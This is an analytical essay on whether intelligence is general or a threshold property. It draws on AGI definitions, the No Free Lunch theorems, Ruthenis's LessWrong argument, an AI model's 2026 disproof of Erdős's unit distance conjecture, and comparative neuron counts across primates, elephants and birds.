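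Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines has a similar weakness. With unlimited time and memory, even a crude learner that tried every possible program until one fitted its data would count as extremely general. The condition of "enough memory" also makes a large difference for people. Someone with pencil and paper could work through a chess program's calculations and eventually find the same move, but only if the paper counts as part of the system. LeCun was judging what a brain can do unaided in a timed game, while Hassabis was judging what it could do with aids and no time limit.

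The inventions are better evidence for Hassabis. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people adapt superbly, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to address, and designing airliners was not one of those tasks. Evolution may have favoured the planning, spatial reasoning and abstract thought used in designing airliners because they helped with other tasks. But abilities that carry over so far from their original purpose are much of what people mean by general intelligence.

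Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, is not objectively good at chess, because it isn't hard to write software that beats him. That argument concerns how well people perform, and doesn't show that they can learn only a narrow range of things. Their example of echolocation is more relevant, although some blind people learn a crude form of it. There are surely tasks that no human could learn. But people have found many of their own blind spots and built machines to cover some of them, so the claim that we can't perceive our blind spots is too strong.

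### No Free Lunch

Both sides refer to the No Free Lunch theorems, mathematical results about learning and search that date mostly from the 1990s. Critics of AGI often cite them. *Response to Blake Richards* quotes Richards, a researcher who agrees with LeCun, as arguing from the premise that no learning algorithm can outperform all others on all tasks. The premise is true, but it implies much less than critics suppose.

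Suppose there are five switches, each either on or off. Three learners know that switches 1, 2 and 3 are on and have to guess the other two. A pattern-follower guesses that both are on, a contrarian guesses that both are off, and the third learner guesses that switch 4 is on and switch 5 is off. The table shows how many guesses each gets right.

| Actual state of switches 4 and 5 | Pattern-follower | Contrarian | Mixed guesser |
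|---|---|---|---|
| On, on | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| On, off | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Off, on | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Off, off | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

If all four outcomes are equally likely, every learner gets half its guesses right on average. Adding switches or using a cleverer learner doesn't change this, because any guess about an unseen switch is right in half of the possible outcomes. David Wolpert proved this in 1996 for all problems with two possible labels, as *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains. The paper also describes a related theorem, that every learner has some task at which it will probably do badly while another learner does perfectly.

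So no learner is best in every case. But suppose that whoever set the switches usually set them alike, so that "on, on" comes up 70% of the time and the other three outcomes 10% each. The pattern-follower now gets an average of 1.6 out of 2 switches right, the mixed guesser 1 and the contrarian 0.4. Wolpert's result doesn't apply here because the outcomes aren't equally likely.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for a no-free-lunch theorem about search, in which a program looks for the best option, such as the highest point in a landscape. All search methods perform equally well on average over a finite set of equally likely landscapes if and only if shuffling the heights in any of them always produces a landscape in the set. Real mountain ranges don't meet this condition, because shuffling the heights on a map of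 the Alps would produce random spikes unlike any range on Earth. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the sets of problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet it either.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data are special because they have short descriptions, or low Kolmogorov complexity. At most about one in a million random strings of zeros and ones can be shortened by 21 bits or more, whereas real datasets can usually be shortened by far more. To test whether neural networks suit such data in general, Goldblum and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on tables of data such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. They turned each number into a pixel, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated. The networks still did well, and a preference for simple solutions was enough to explain almost all of their success.

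They found a similar preference in GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, which gave exponentially lower probabilities to more complex number sequences. Larger versions had a stronger preference. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, with random connection strengths, tended to produce simple sequences. That part of the preference can't have come from training data, so it must come from the network's design and the way developers set its starting values.

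Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the No Free Lunch theorems "should play no part" in discussions of what assumptions to build into a model. This is a persuasive reply to people who think the theorems rule out broad learning. But broad learning still assumes some distribution of tasks, as Majumdar points out, and here the distribution favours problems with short descriptions. That class is very large and seems to include most of what people want to learn, but current networks don't cover all of it. Goldblum and colleagues note that a transformer does a limited amount of computation on each input and fails at some simple problems with recursive structure, where a pattern recurs inside itself, like brackets within brackets.

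### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from No Free Lunch and want AI researchers to give up generality as a goal. They sort existing definitions of AGI by whether an AI must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. They also sort them by which tasks count: all tasks, all important ones, all those humans can do, or all the important ones humans can do.

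They then apply three criteria. The goal must be feasible, the definition must be consistent (if it claims generality, it must really be general), and people must be able to assess progress towards it. Every definition in their table fails at least one:

| Definition | Criterion it fails | Goldfeder and colleagues' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Feasible | No finite system could be strong in every computable environment |
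| Morris and colleagues | Feasible | Finite resources don't allow such broad performance without a focus on adaptation |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Consistent | Human cognition isn't general |
| Chollet | Consistent | Chollet himself calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense |
| Hassabis: almost any cognitive task humans can do | Consistent | It covers only human tasks, and only cognitive ones |
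| OpenAI's Charter | Assessable | Testing it would take an ever-growing set of tasks |

The Charter's definition actually appears twice in their table. The other time they credit it to Morris and colleagues, and it fails on consistency.

The complaint about the Charter is fair, but some of the other verdicts are too harsh. Legg and Hutter's measure has no pass mark, so it doesn't require any agent to do well everywhere. Morris and colleagues ask for a wide range of tasks, not an infinite one. The failures of consistency all depend on taking "general" to mean "without exception", but a general hospital is called general even though it doesn't treat every disease.

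Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system which spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has none left for each one. But this assumes that nothing learned for one task can be used for another. A student who has learned algebra doesn't have to relearn it for physics or accounting. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, but can do harm when they compete for a network's capacity. Their best example of specialisation is AlphaFold, which made large gains in predicting the shapes of proteins because its developers designed and trained it for that task alone. They conclude that the AI that predicts protein shapes shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. That may well be good engineering advice, but it doesn't show that one system couldn't learn both.

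They propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills.

### Generality under another name

If generality includes what a system can learn to handle, SAI is extremely general. It would have to be able to learn every human job, from surgery to plumbing, to a superhuman standard, and then learn tasks beyond those jobs. This definition is broader than most of those it is meant to replace, and it requires better performance. Goldfeder and colleagues seem to object to the word "general" much more than to generality itself.

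Unlike definitions based on performance, the definition of SAI doesn't require a system to have all its skills at once. One copy of a learner could specialize in proteins and another in laundry, with each copy fairly narrow. Chollet made much the same distinction between a skill and the process that produced it. Goldfeder and colleagues say his definition is the closest to theirs, although they reject his use of humans as the benchmark.

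But defining intelligence by what a system can learn, instead of what it can do, doesn't avoid the No Free Lunch problem, because Wolpert's theorem is about learners. SAI is feasible only if its scope leaves out the useless tasks, and definitions based on human abilities leave most of those out too. Goldfeder and colleagues mention economic value and social agreement as possible standards for usefulness but leave others to decide which tasks count.

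Speed isn't a sufficient measure either. A system that could learn any of ten card games in an hour, but nothing else, would be faster than one that took a day to learn any of a thousand trades, yet the second would be closer to what Goldfeder and colleagues want. A speed test also favours a system that has practised something similar, so GPT-6 Astra's quick wins on the ARC-AGI-3 games don't by themselves show superhuman adaptation.

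Goldfeder and colleagues expect fast adaptation to require a mixture of specialised modules and world models, which predict how a situation will change, rather than one large language model. They cite LeCun's argument that if a model writes one token at a time and each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, the probability that *n* tokens in a row are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, that is 37% after 100 tokens and about 0.004% after 1,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that one wrong token spoils the answer. A model that detects and corrects its mistakes can do much better. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that SAI doesn't require a particular architecture, so a language model that learned quickly enough would qualify.

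Researchers who still use the term AGI also want adaptability. The Decoder reports that in May 2026 Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Gemini at Hassabis's company, said he would probably have called current models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. But he said they still couldn't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

### One capacity or many

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) offers a reason why experts can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that brains and machines have to different degrees, so it makes sense to rank them. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a kind of creature and its surroundings, with no common scale.

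One of their examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking how far it has gone and in what directions. This method would work badly in a forest full of obstacles, where landmarks would be a better guide. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a path, by different methods. A pluralist would answer that "finding a path" is an observer's description, and that the ant and the person face different problems.

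Realists and pluralists also interpret results from AI differently:

| Evidence | Realist reading | Pluralist reading |
|---|---|---|
| Larger language models improve on many kinds of test | The models are approaching a general capacity | Developers have fitted the models to tests that people chose |
| An ability appears suddenly as models grow | The models have gained a new ability | Pass-or-fail scoring makes gradual progress look sudden |
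| A model fails at planning or physical common sense | More training or better engineering will fix it | The model works in a fundamentally different way from people |

Hassabis attributes the invention of both chess and the 747 to one very flexible human capacity. LeCun concludes from how badly humans play chess that evolution equipped their brains for particular purposes.

But neither man fits his label exactly. Hassabis concedes that finite systems have to specialise. LeCun told the podcast that intelligence comes down to predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan, which is a single account of intelligence. SAI would also rank every system by how fast it learns, and a strict pluralist would reject any such ranking. Oldenburg and colleagues allow for mixed positions, such as believing in one underlying process while testing each ability separately.

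Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with strict pluralism. If any way of thinking that suits its surroundings counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Realists must show that the common process exists, and they can't do so with a formula that adds up scores from different environments, because the formula already assumes it.

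Oldenburg and colleagues regard disagreements of this kind as philosophical and doubt that more data will settle them, but data may help settle one part of this dispute. If a single capacity underlies many skills, learning one thing should often help with apparently unrelated things. It mostly shouldn't if the capacities are separate. The success of picture networks on airline delays is some evidence of shared structure, and cases where training on one task damages another are evidence of its limits. Researchers can measure how often training on one task helps or damages another in a given kind of system.

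## Generality as a threshold in the design of a mind

If one capacity underlies many skills, minds might have it in degrees, or each mind might either have it or lack it. Thane Ruthenis (2023) argues in the LessWrong post *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that generality is a feature of how a mind works, and that a system either has it or doesn't, "with nothing in-between". Ruthenis concludes that safety methods developed on weaker AI systems would fail once a system crossed the threshold, but one can judge the theory of intelligence separately from this conclusion about safety.

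### The case for a threshold

Some abilities, such as Turing-completeness, are all-or-nothing. A system that falls even slightly short of Turing-completeness can never carry out some computations, however long it runs. Hassabis compared brains with Turing machines to defend the claim that human intelligence is general. Ruthenis uses the comparison to suggest that generality arrives all at once, and adds an analogy with probability theory. A few simple requirements for consistent reasoning permit only one set of rules for handling uncertainty, so anything that reasons well has to follow them. These analogies show that intelligence could have a threshold, perhaps with only one way to cross it, but they don't show that such a threshold exists.

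Ruthenis then argues that humans are past the threshold because they can imagine any structure that mathematics can describe. They cope with large structures by treating many parts as one unit, as when they think of a long series of chess moves as a strategy or a mass of traders as a market. These units follow different rules from their parts, but people learn those rules too. Some systems are too complex to hold in the head, which Ruthenis regards as a quantitative limit that pen and paper can ease.

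Any capable agent would supposedly need the same ability. The world is far larger than a mind, so a mind has to work with compressed descriptions of it. These are possible because the world has regular patterns at many levels, from particles to politics. But the patterns at one level are a poor guide to those at the next, so an agent that could represent only certain kinds of pattern would eventually meet something it couldn't model. This last step is too strong, because a spider gets by in the same universe by dealing with only a small part of it.

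In the replies under the post, Ruthenis says that a universally capable system needs one part that builds models of any new domain, including abstract ones, and another that can plan with any model the first produces.

Suppose you lost all memory of tic-tac-toe, and someone explained the rules and gave you an hour to think before you played a machine that moves at random. You would probably win easily. Even before imagining a game, you might notice that the centre square lies on four winning lines, a corner on three and an edge square on two. A mind with only the modelling part could store the rules, but it would have to find good moves by trial and error.

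With both parts, a system could handle a task entirely new to it from a description alone. It could also invent a concept, plan with it and build further concepts on it without a trainer correcting each stage. The same mechanism would therefore let it handle novelty and act autonomously. The argument is stronger for novelty than for autonomy. Ruthenis reasonably says that every step of such planning needs a goal, but a user could supply that goal. An expert that waits for instructions after each step might have both parts and still have almost no autonomy.

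### General but weak

A mind could cross the threshold and still perform badly. Its general part might have little memory or computing power, instincts might override it, or the mind might rarely use it or have no skill in directing it. Ruthenis points out that humans with modern-sized brains lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before they built civilisations. An AI could likewise acquire the mechanism some time before its abilities changed much.

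This keeps generality separate from capability level, but it makes the theory hard to test. A weakly general system would still do most things by habit, so it would behave much like a system that had only excellent habits. Ruthenis accepts this, and puts language models in the range where nobody can tell from their behavior whether they are general.

### Deutsch's jump to universality

David Deutsch, a quantum physicist at Oxford, had already described what he calls a jump to universality, in which a small improvement suddenly gives a system unlimited reach within its field. An alphabet, for example, can spell every word in its language, including words not yet invented, whereas a script with one sign per word needs a new sign for each new word. The alphabet has this reach even if the people who developed it only wanted to write a few more names.

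Deutsch applies the idea to people. *The Beginning of Infinity*, a Physics Today review of his book of the same name, describes the book's theme as the unlimited problem-solving ability of reason in search of explanations. People guess at explanations, criticise them and keep those that survive. An explanation is good if its details are hard to change without spoiling it. Deutsch thinks anyone who can find explanations this way can, in principle, understand anything that anyone else can.

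Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, writes that for most of our species' history our ancestors were "barely people", and that inadequate brains were not the reason. His threshold must then lie in what people did with their brains, not in their anatomy. Ruthenis explains the same long delay by saying that the mechanism was present but weak. The delay fits both accounts, and it would also fit a slow build-up of knowledge with no threshold.

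Deutsch also denies that an AI gets closer to thinking by getting better at "pretending to think", according to a quotation in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum discussion. One commenter there disputes universality itself, arguing that people have finite memories and can't wipe and reload their brains, so inborn ways of thinking may put some theories permanently out of reach. This is a better objection than finite memory alone, because paper extends a person's memory but doesn't necessarily help them form a concept that their brain can't represent.

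### A bar that computers already pass

cfoster0, the most persistent critic in the comments on Ruthenis's post, objects that Turing-completeness is an extremely low bar. One system that meets it is Rule 110, an endless row of cells that are each on or off. At every step, an off cell turns on if the cell to its right is on, and an on cell turns off if both its neighbours are on. With a suitable starting pattern, Rule 110 can carry out any computation. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* attributes the same power to wiki templates and to repeated find-and-replace commands in a text editor. If generality is like Turing-completeness, cfoster0 asks, couldn't the simple neural networks of 1995 already have had it?

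Ruthenis replies that Turing-completeness is only a precondition and that the planner matters more. But programmers have also had general planners for decades. The General Problem Solver, an early AI program, was one attempt, and practical approximations of AIXI were others. None became a capable mind. According to cfoster0, most of the gains came from other changes, such as algorithms suited to particular abilities.

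Ruthenis answers that the right planner is useful only to a mind that already has a detailed model of the world and a large stock of rules of thumb. A small network would gain nothing from it, so the networks of 1995 would not have learned it. Ruthenis adds that if the planner worked in simple systems, researchers who wrote AI programs by hand last century would have found it.

The answer is coherent, but it weakens the original analogy. Turing-completeness doesn't depend on how long a computation takes, so by that standard even a planner that blindly tried every strategy would be general. Ruthenis's argument requires a planner that finds good strategies quickly, and speed comes in degrees. There may be a threshold in efficient planning, but Turing-completeness gives no reason to expect one.

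The critic helpfully distinguishes three places where a jump might have happened:

| Where the jump might be | cfoster0's view |
|---|---|
| Basic architecture, such as memory combined with rules for using it | The threshold is real, but very low, and computers passed it long ago |
| The algorithm for learning and planning | Several general ones exist, none of them efficient at everything, and nothing suggests that humans have a special one |
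| Content, meaning the concepts and knowledge a mind has gathered | Humans changed enormously, but gradually |

Only the first two rows concern the design of a mind, and Ruthenis's claim belongs in the second.

### Crossing a line gradually

Another commenter accepts that universality is binary but denies that reaching it would cause a sudden jump in ability. A system's learned rules of thumb could become steadily more complex and general until they covered everything. On this view, the language models of 2023 might already have been universal.

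A third commenter uses the sum of a series to illustrate how this could happen. Suppose a mind starts with one idea, and each idea leads on average to *r* more. The total number of ideas is 1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1.

| *r* | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total ideas | 2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 | 10 | No limit |

A mind eventually runs out of ideas if its *r* is below 1 and never does otherwise, so 1 is a real threshold. But crossing it makes little difference at first. Over the first ten terms, a mind with an *r* of 0.99 has about 9.6 ideas and one with an *r* of 1.01 has about 10.5. A small change in quantity can therefore produce an all-or-nothing property that takes a long time to show.

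Ruthenis replies that universality makes a system self-sustaining. Once past the threshold, the system can build chains of concepts by itself, without needing experiments or a trainer's rewards to correct it in each new domain. The commenter who expects no jump answers that this changes the rate of progress, not the level, and that other feedback loops already exist, such as AI that helps researchers build better AI.

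Ruthenis expects the new loop to be much faster because thinking is faster than experimenting, and existing data may already be enough to settle many unsolved questions. For example, AI systems predict protein shapes better than any method people devised by hand, so the data held more information than people had extracted from it. But those systems are narrow, so their success is weak evidence of what a general mind would gain from crossing a threshold.

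### Understanding as accumulated work

The third row of cfoster0's table offers an explanation of human generality that doesn't require a special planner. The world was once as incomprehensible to humans as to other species. Language then let people pool their observations and pass them on, and over many generations they built better concepts and instruments. A modern student can learn physics largely because other people have already worked most of it out.

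Ruthenis replies that culture depends on crossing the threshold. A listener can learn from a description only if they can plan with concepts they have never tried out, so a species without the general planner would get little from language. This would make culture a consequence of generality rather than a rival explanation. The critic thinks many animals already have the necessary learning abilities and lack only language. Evidence from animals may help settle this disagreement.

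Ruthenis also predicts that if general intelligence did not exist, people would keep running into things they were fundamentally unable to understand. They might watch an octopus carry out a useful series of actions and never work out why it succeeded. In fact, people seem able to understand any animal's behaviour. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since nobody can list the ideas that humans are unable to have. And if everything works by regular mechanisms, as both sides believe, patient study would gradually make the world comprehensible with or without a threshold.

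Both accounts give organisation outside the brain an important role. Writing, mathematical notation and schools resemble the harness around an AI model. If they account for most of human understanding, generality could be architectural, in the broad sense that includes such external structures, and still have grown slowly.

### Language models as recombination

Ruthenis wrote the post in 2023, when GPT-4 was new, and argued that language models had not crossed the threshold. If someone writes that vulpnftj = −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj, a model answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that string used as a variable. Ruthenis attributes this to a routine for variables, built during training, into which the model inserts the new name and its value. Routines for solving equations sit above this one, and routines for mathematical reasoning in general sit above those.

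A model could combine the routines it learned in training in enough ways to handle almost any prompt, but it could not create a new routine without more training. It would have "zero fluid intelligence", meaning it would lack the ability people use on new problems.

Ruthenis accepts that training ever larger models on ever more varied problems would eventually produce general intelligence, but expects this to be prohibitively expensive, somewhat like listing an answer to every possible question. Ruthenis gives less than a 2% chance that GPT-4 was already weakly general, and about a 70% chance that the training methods of the time, or obvious changes to them, could not produce the general mechanism.

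Success at new games would not convince Ruthenis that a model is general, because a new game might resemble several the model had already seen. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are open to the same doubt. Inventing a new field of science would be decisive, but most humans couldn't do that either. Mathematical research lies between the two, and AI has made a great deal of progress there since 2023.

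### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a line give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, because each interior point has four neighbours one unit away and each pair involves two points.

Shrinking a grid can produce more pairs of points at distance 1. On a grid with whole-number coordinates, a point has 12 others at distance 5, since 5² equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². If the whole grid shrinks to a fifth of its size, those distances become 1, and a large grid of n points has about 6n such pairs. Other distances give even more pairs. For example, a point on the original grid has 32 others at distance √1105, because 1105 is a sum of two squares in several ways.

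By choosing such distances well, Erdős got about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and he conjectured that it must in every arrangement. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ stays the same as *n* grows. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014.

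The model replaced the whole-number grid with a series of more elaborate number systems, each of which forms a grid in a space of many dimensions. The construction projects the grid points in a limited region onto a plane, preserving many unit distances. Erdős had used more and more prime numbers within one number system to create equal distances, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and increased the number of dimensions.

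In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain why people had missed this. The nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof, then added separate comments. Sawin notes that the most natural extension of Erdős's method, using one larger number system, does no better than the original grid, so there was no hint that a growing series of number systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample. He had thought of increasing the dimensions but found the prospect "very scary" because such attempts often fail.

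### How new was the idea?

The ingredients of the proof already existed. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) stresses that the towers of number systems came from a part of mathematics with entirely different purposes. Alon and colleagues add that others had already used such towers to pack spheres and design codes. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The number theorist Arul Shankar, however, counts the proof as evidence that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas".

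Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests measuring the difference by finding the shortest series of hints from which experts could reconstruct a proof. If the hints total *k* bits and the reconstruction takes time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because a solver without hints could try all 2^k possibilities. A 10-bit hint allows 1,024 possibilities, and a 40-bit hint allows about a trillion.

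For the unit distance problem, he thinks the hints would be fairly short. An expert would need to be told to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to use a series of growing number systems with limited primes. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's famous proof about a related problem would need many more, because it relied on several surprising ideas. He admits this is speculation, but the measure is useful here because it makes novelty a matter of degree. Recombining known methods and inventing new ones would then differ in how much a solver has to search, with no definite line between them.

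### What the disproof refutes

Ruthenis wrote that language models' ideas seemed "stale", and that the models had made no scientific breakthroughs and seemed less creative than an ordinary person. That is no longer true of AI models. Gowers would have recommended the unit distance proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites later examples, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, and ten advances that OpenAI published in August. An internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem the following month.

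Ruthenis's larger theory is harder to defend than the description of the models. Ruthenis claims that a system below the threshold won't contribute novel results to research. Either the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture is past the threshold, or it is still below it, in which case recombination is enough for major discoveries and crossing the threshold matters much less than Ruthenis claims.

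In the replies to the post, Ruthenis allows that a model might make a discovery without any new concepts, by connecting two distant fields that no single person knows well. The disproof fits this description closely. The model combined great patience with wide knowledge. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, says that a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture most experts believed, persist with other number systems and know the relevant theory.

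But people also make discoveries by connecting distant fields, and nobody takes this as evidence that they lack general intelligence. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, thinks a group of suitable experts would have found the counterexample if someone had assembled them to look for one. If recombining ideas counts as general thought when those experts do it, it is hard to see why it shouldn't count when a model does it.

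### Size or training?

The disproof doesn't show that a larger version of GPT-4 would have been enough. OpenAI describes the newer model as a general-purpose reasoning model, with neither special training in mathematics nor software to guide its search for a proof. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't give the model's size or explain how it was trained. Since 2023, companies have also begun training models to reason at length, which changes both design and scale.

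Ruthenis expected general AI to require an advance in design about as important as the transformer, but allowed that a very simple change might be enough. The 70% forecast looks wrong if training models to reason was an obvious change, but not if it was the missing advance. Ruthenis never said which changes would count as obvious, so the forecast can't be used to decide between size and design.

A different experiment shows how much the software around a model can contribute. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a harness that had many agents running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro work on the unit distance problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the harness passed partial results, objections and failed attempts from one round to the next. The agents produced a 22-page draft with the same central construction as OpenAI's proof. The developers ran the experiment after OpenAI's announcement,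 so they already knew the conjecture was false.

This is close to a test that Ruthenis had proposed. An AI would learn an obscure field of mathematics only up to a past date, then try to reproduce later discoveries in small steps. It could reach the last of them only by reusing concepts it had formed along the way, which Ruthenis would let it keep in its context window. Fifteen rounds on one problem are a much shorter chain than decades of discoveries in a field, but a harness with this kind of memory would be a sensible way to attempt the full test.

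## Brains: size, neuron numbers and organisation

Outsiders can't tell how much size contributed to the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. The effect of size is easier to study in brains, because evolution has produced the same broad layout at many sizes and biologists can count the cells. Mammal brains vary in mass more than 100,000-fold. Whales and elephants have the largest brains but are not the most versatile animals, so size alone doesn't make a mind general.

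### The primate rule

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Roberto Lent developed a quick way to count neurons. They turn brain tissue into a soup of loose cell nuclei, stain the nuclei that come from neurons, count a sample under a microscope and multiply up. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, compared such counts across 41 species and found two rules for the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain:

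Primates: cortex mass grows as (number of neurons)^1.09

Other mammals: cortex mass grows as (number of neurons)^1.69

A primate cortex with ten times as many neurons as another primate's is about 12 times as heavy. In other mammals, the same increase in neurons makes the cortex about 49 times as heavy, because their neurons get larger as their number grows. Primates can therefore add neurons without needing an enormous head.

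Humans fit the primate rule. They have about 86 billion neurons, while *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas. The exact human figure is disputed. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024) argues that nobody can properly justify the current estimates, while *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025) defends them. But no plausible correction would bring the human number down to the chimpanzee's.

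Human brains also resemble those of other primates in their anatomy. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* describes few differences in kind, and even the two areas best known for their role in language have counterparts in other species. However, proportions change with brain size, so the design is only roughly fixed even among primates. According to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex (the bulk of the cortex) in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and about 10% in small primates.

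### Do larger-brained primates do better on tests?

Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, combined decades of published experiments on 24 genera of primates. The experiments used nine kinds of problem, such as working food off a bent wire or choosing which of several crossed strings was tied to a treat. Deaner and colleagues gave each genus a single score for overall ability, and these scores correctly predicted which of two genera ranked higher in 194 of 229 comparisons (85%). Great apes did best overall, and no genus stood out on one kind of problem.

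The 85% figure is good evidence that some primates do better than others across many tasks. It is less impressive than it sounds, though, because a coin toss would get half the comparisons right, and Deaner and colleagues had derived the numbers from the same rankings.

A second study by Deaner and others tested which of eight measures of brain size best predicted these overall scores. Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!* reports that whole-brain size and neocortex size both predicted them well, but measures that corrected for body size did not. This surprised the researchers, because biologists had long assumed that large animals need large brains mainly to run large bodies.

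The usual correction for body size is the encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body. Humans score 7 or 8, the highest of any species. But capuchin monkeys score higher than gorillas, even though gorillas do better on most cognitive tests, and the African elephant scores 1.3, about the same as a camel or a squirrel. In *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, Willemet (2013) also objects that brain mass rises with body mass at different rates in different groups, so no single expected value exists for mammals.

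Deaner still thought body size was relevant. He pointed out that men have larger brains than women on average, although there are no consistent sex differences in IQ, and that it was hard to imagine elephants and whales being smarter than people. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* also stresses that the evidence is almost entirely correlational. For instance, large-brained primates tend to live longer, and a long life gives an animal more time to benefit from learning.

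There is a reasonable case that a larger brain makes a primate more capable across a range of tasks. This pattern resembles the scaling laws that relate a neural network's size to its performance, although evolution never changed brain size alone.

### The elephant's extra neurons

The African elephant is the obvious challenge, because its brain is about three times as heavy as a person's. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted the cells in the brain of one adult male:

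| | Human | African elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | About 1.5 kg | 4.6 kg |
| Cortex mass | 1.2 kg | 2.8 kg |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 86 billion | 257 billion |
| Neurons in the cortex | 16.3 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebellum | 69 billion | 251 billion |
| Neurons elsewhere | 0.7 billion | 0.7 billion |
| Neurons beneath each square millimetre of cortex | 80,064 | 10,752 |

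The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Its cortex has about a third as many neurons as the human cortex, though it is more than twice as heavy. By the rule for non-primates, an elephant's cortex would have to weigh about 17 kg to hold as many neurons as a person's. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the extra neurons in the cerebellum may help the elephant control its trunk or process the very low sounds it uses to communicate.

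They conclude that human abilities correlate with the number of neurons in the cortex, not in the whole brain. This is plausible, but it is partly a revision to accommodate the elephant. Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that the total number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum mattered, and elephants have three times as many of these as humans. Leaving out the cerebellum needs some justification besides the fact that it puts humans ahead. Magielse, Heuer and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, review evidence that the cerebellum also contributes to working memory, decisions and understanding other people. They think that its connections with the cortex matter, and that the parts with these connections grew especially large in apes and humans. If so, the elephant's cerebellum may contribute less to thought because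 of where its signals come from, which is a difference in wiring rather than in neuron numbers.

Humans may not rank first even by number of cortical neurons. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, roughly twice the human number. However, they used a different counting method from Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, whose 41 species included no whales.

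### Small brains with many neurons, or few

Brain weight is a poor guide to neuron numbers when comparing birds with primates. A blue-and-yellow macaw's brain weighs about 21 grams, roughly a quarter as much as a rhesus macaque's. But in 2016, Seweryn Olkowicz, Herculano-Houzel and others reported that the macaw has about 1.9 billion neurons in its pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the cortex, while the macaque has about 1.7 billion in its cortex. Parrots and songbirds have small, tightly packed neurons. Ravens have about 1.2 billion neurons in the pallium, and when Simone Pika and colleagues gave eight young ravens tests designed for primates, the birds did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on most of them, though not on the spatial ones.

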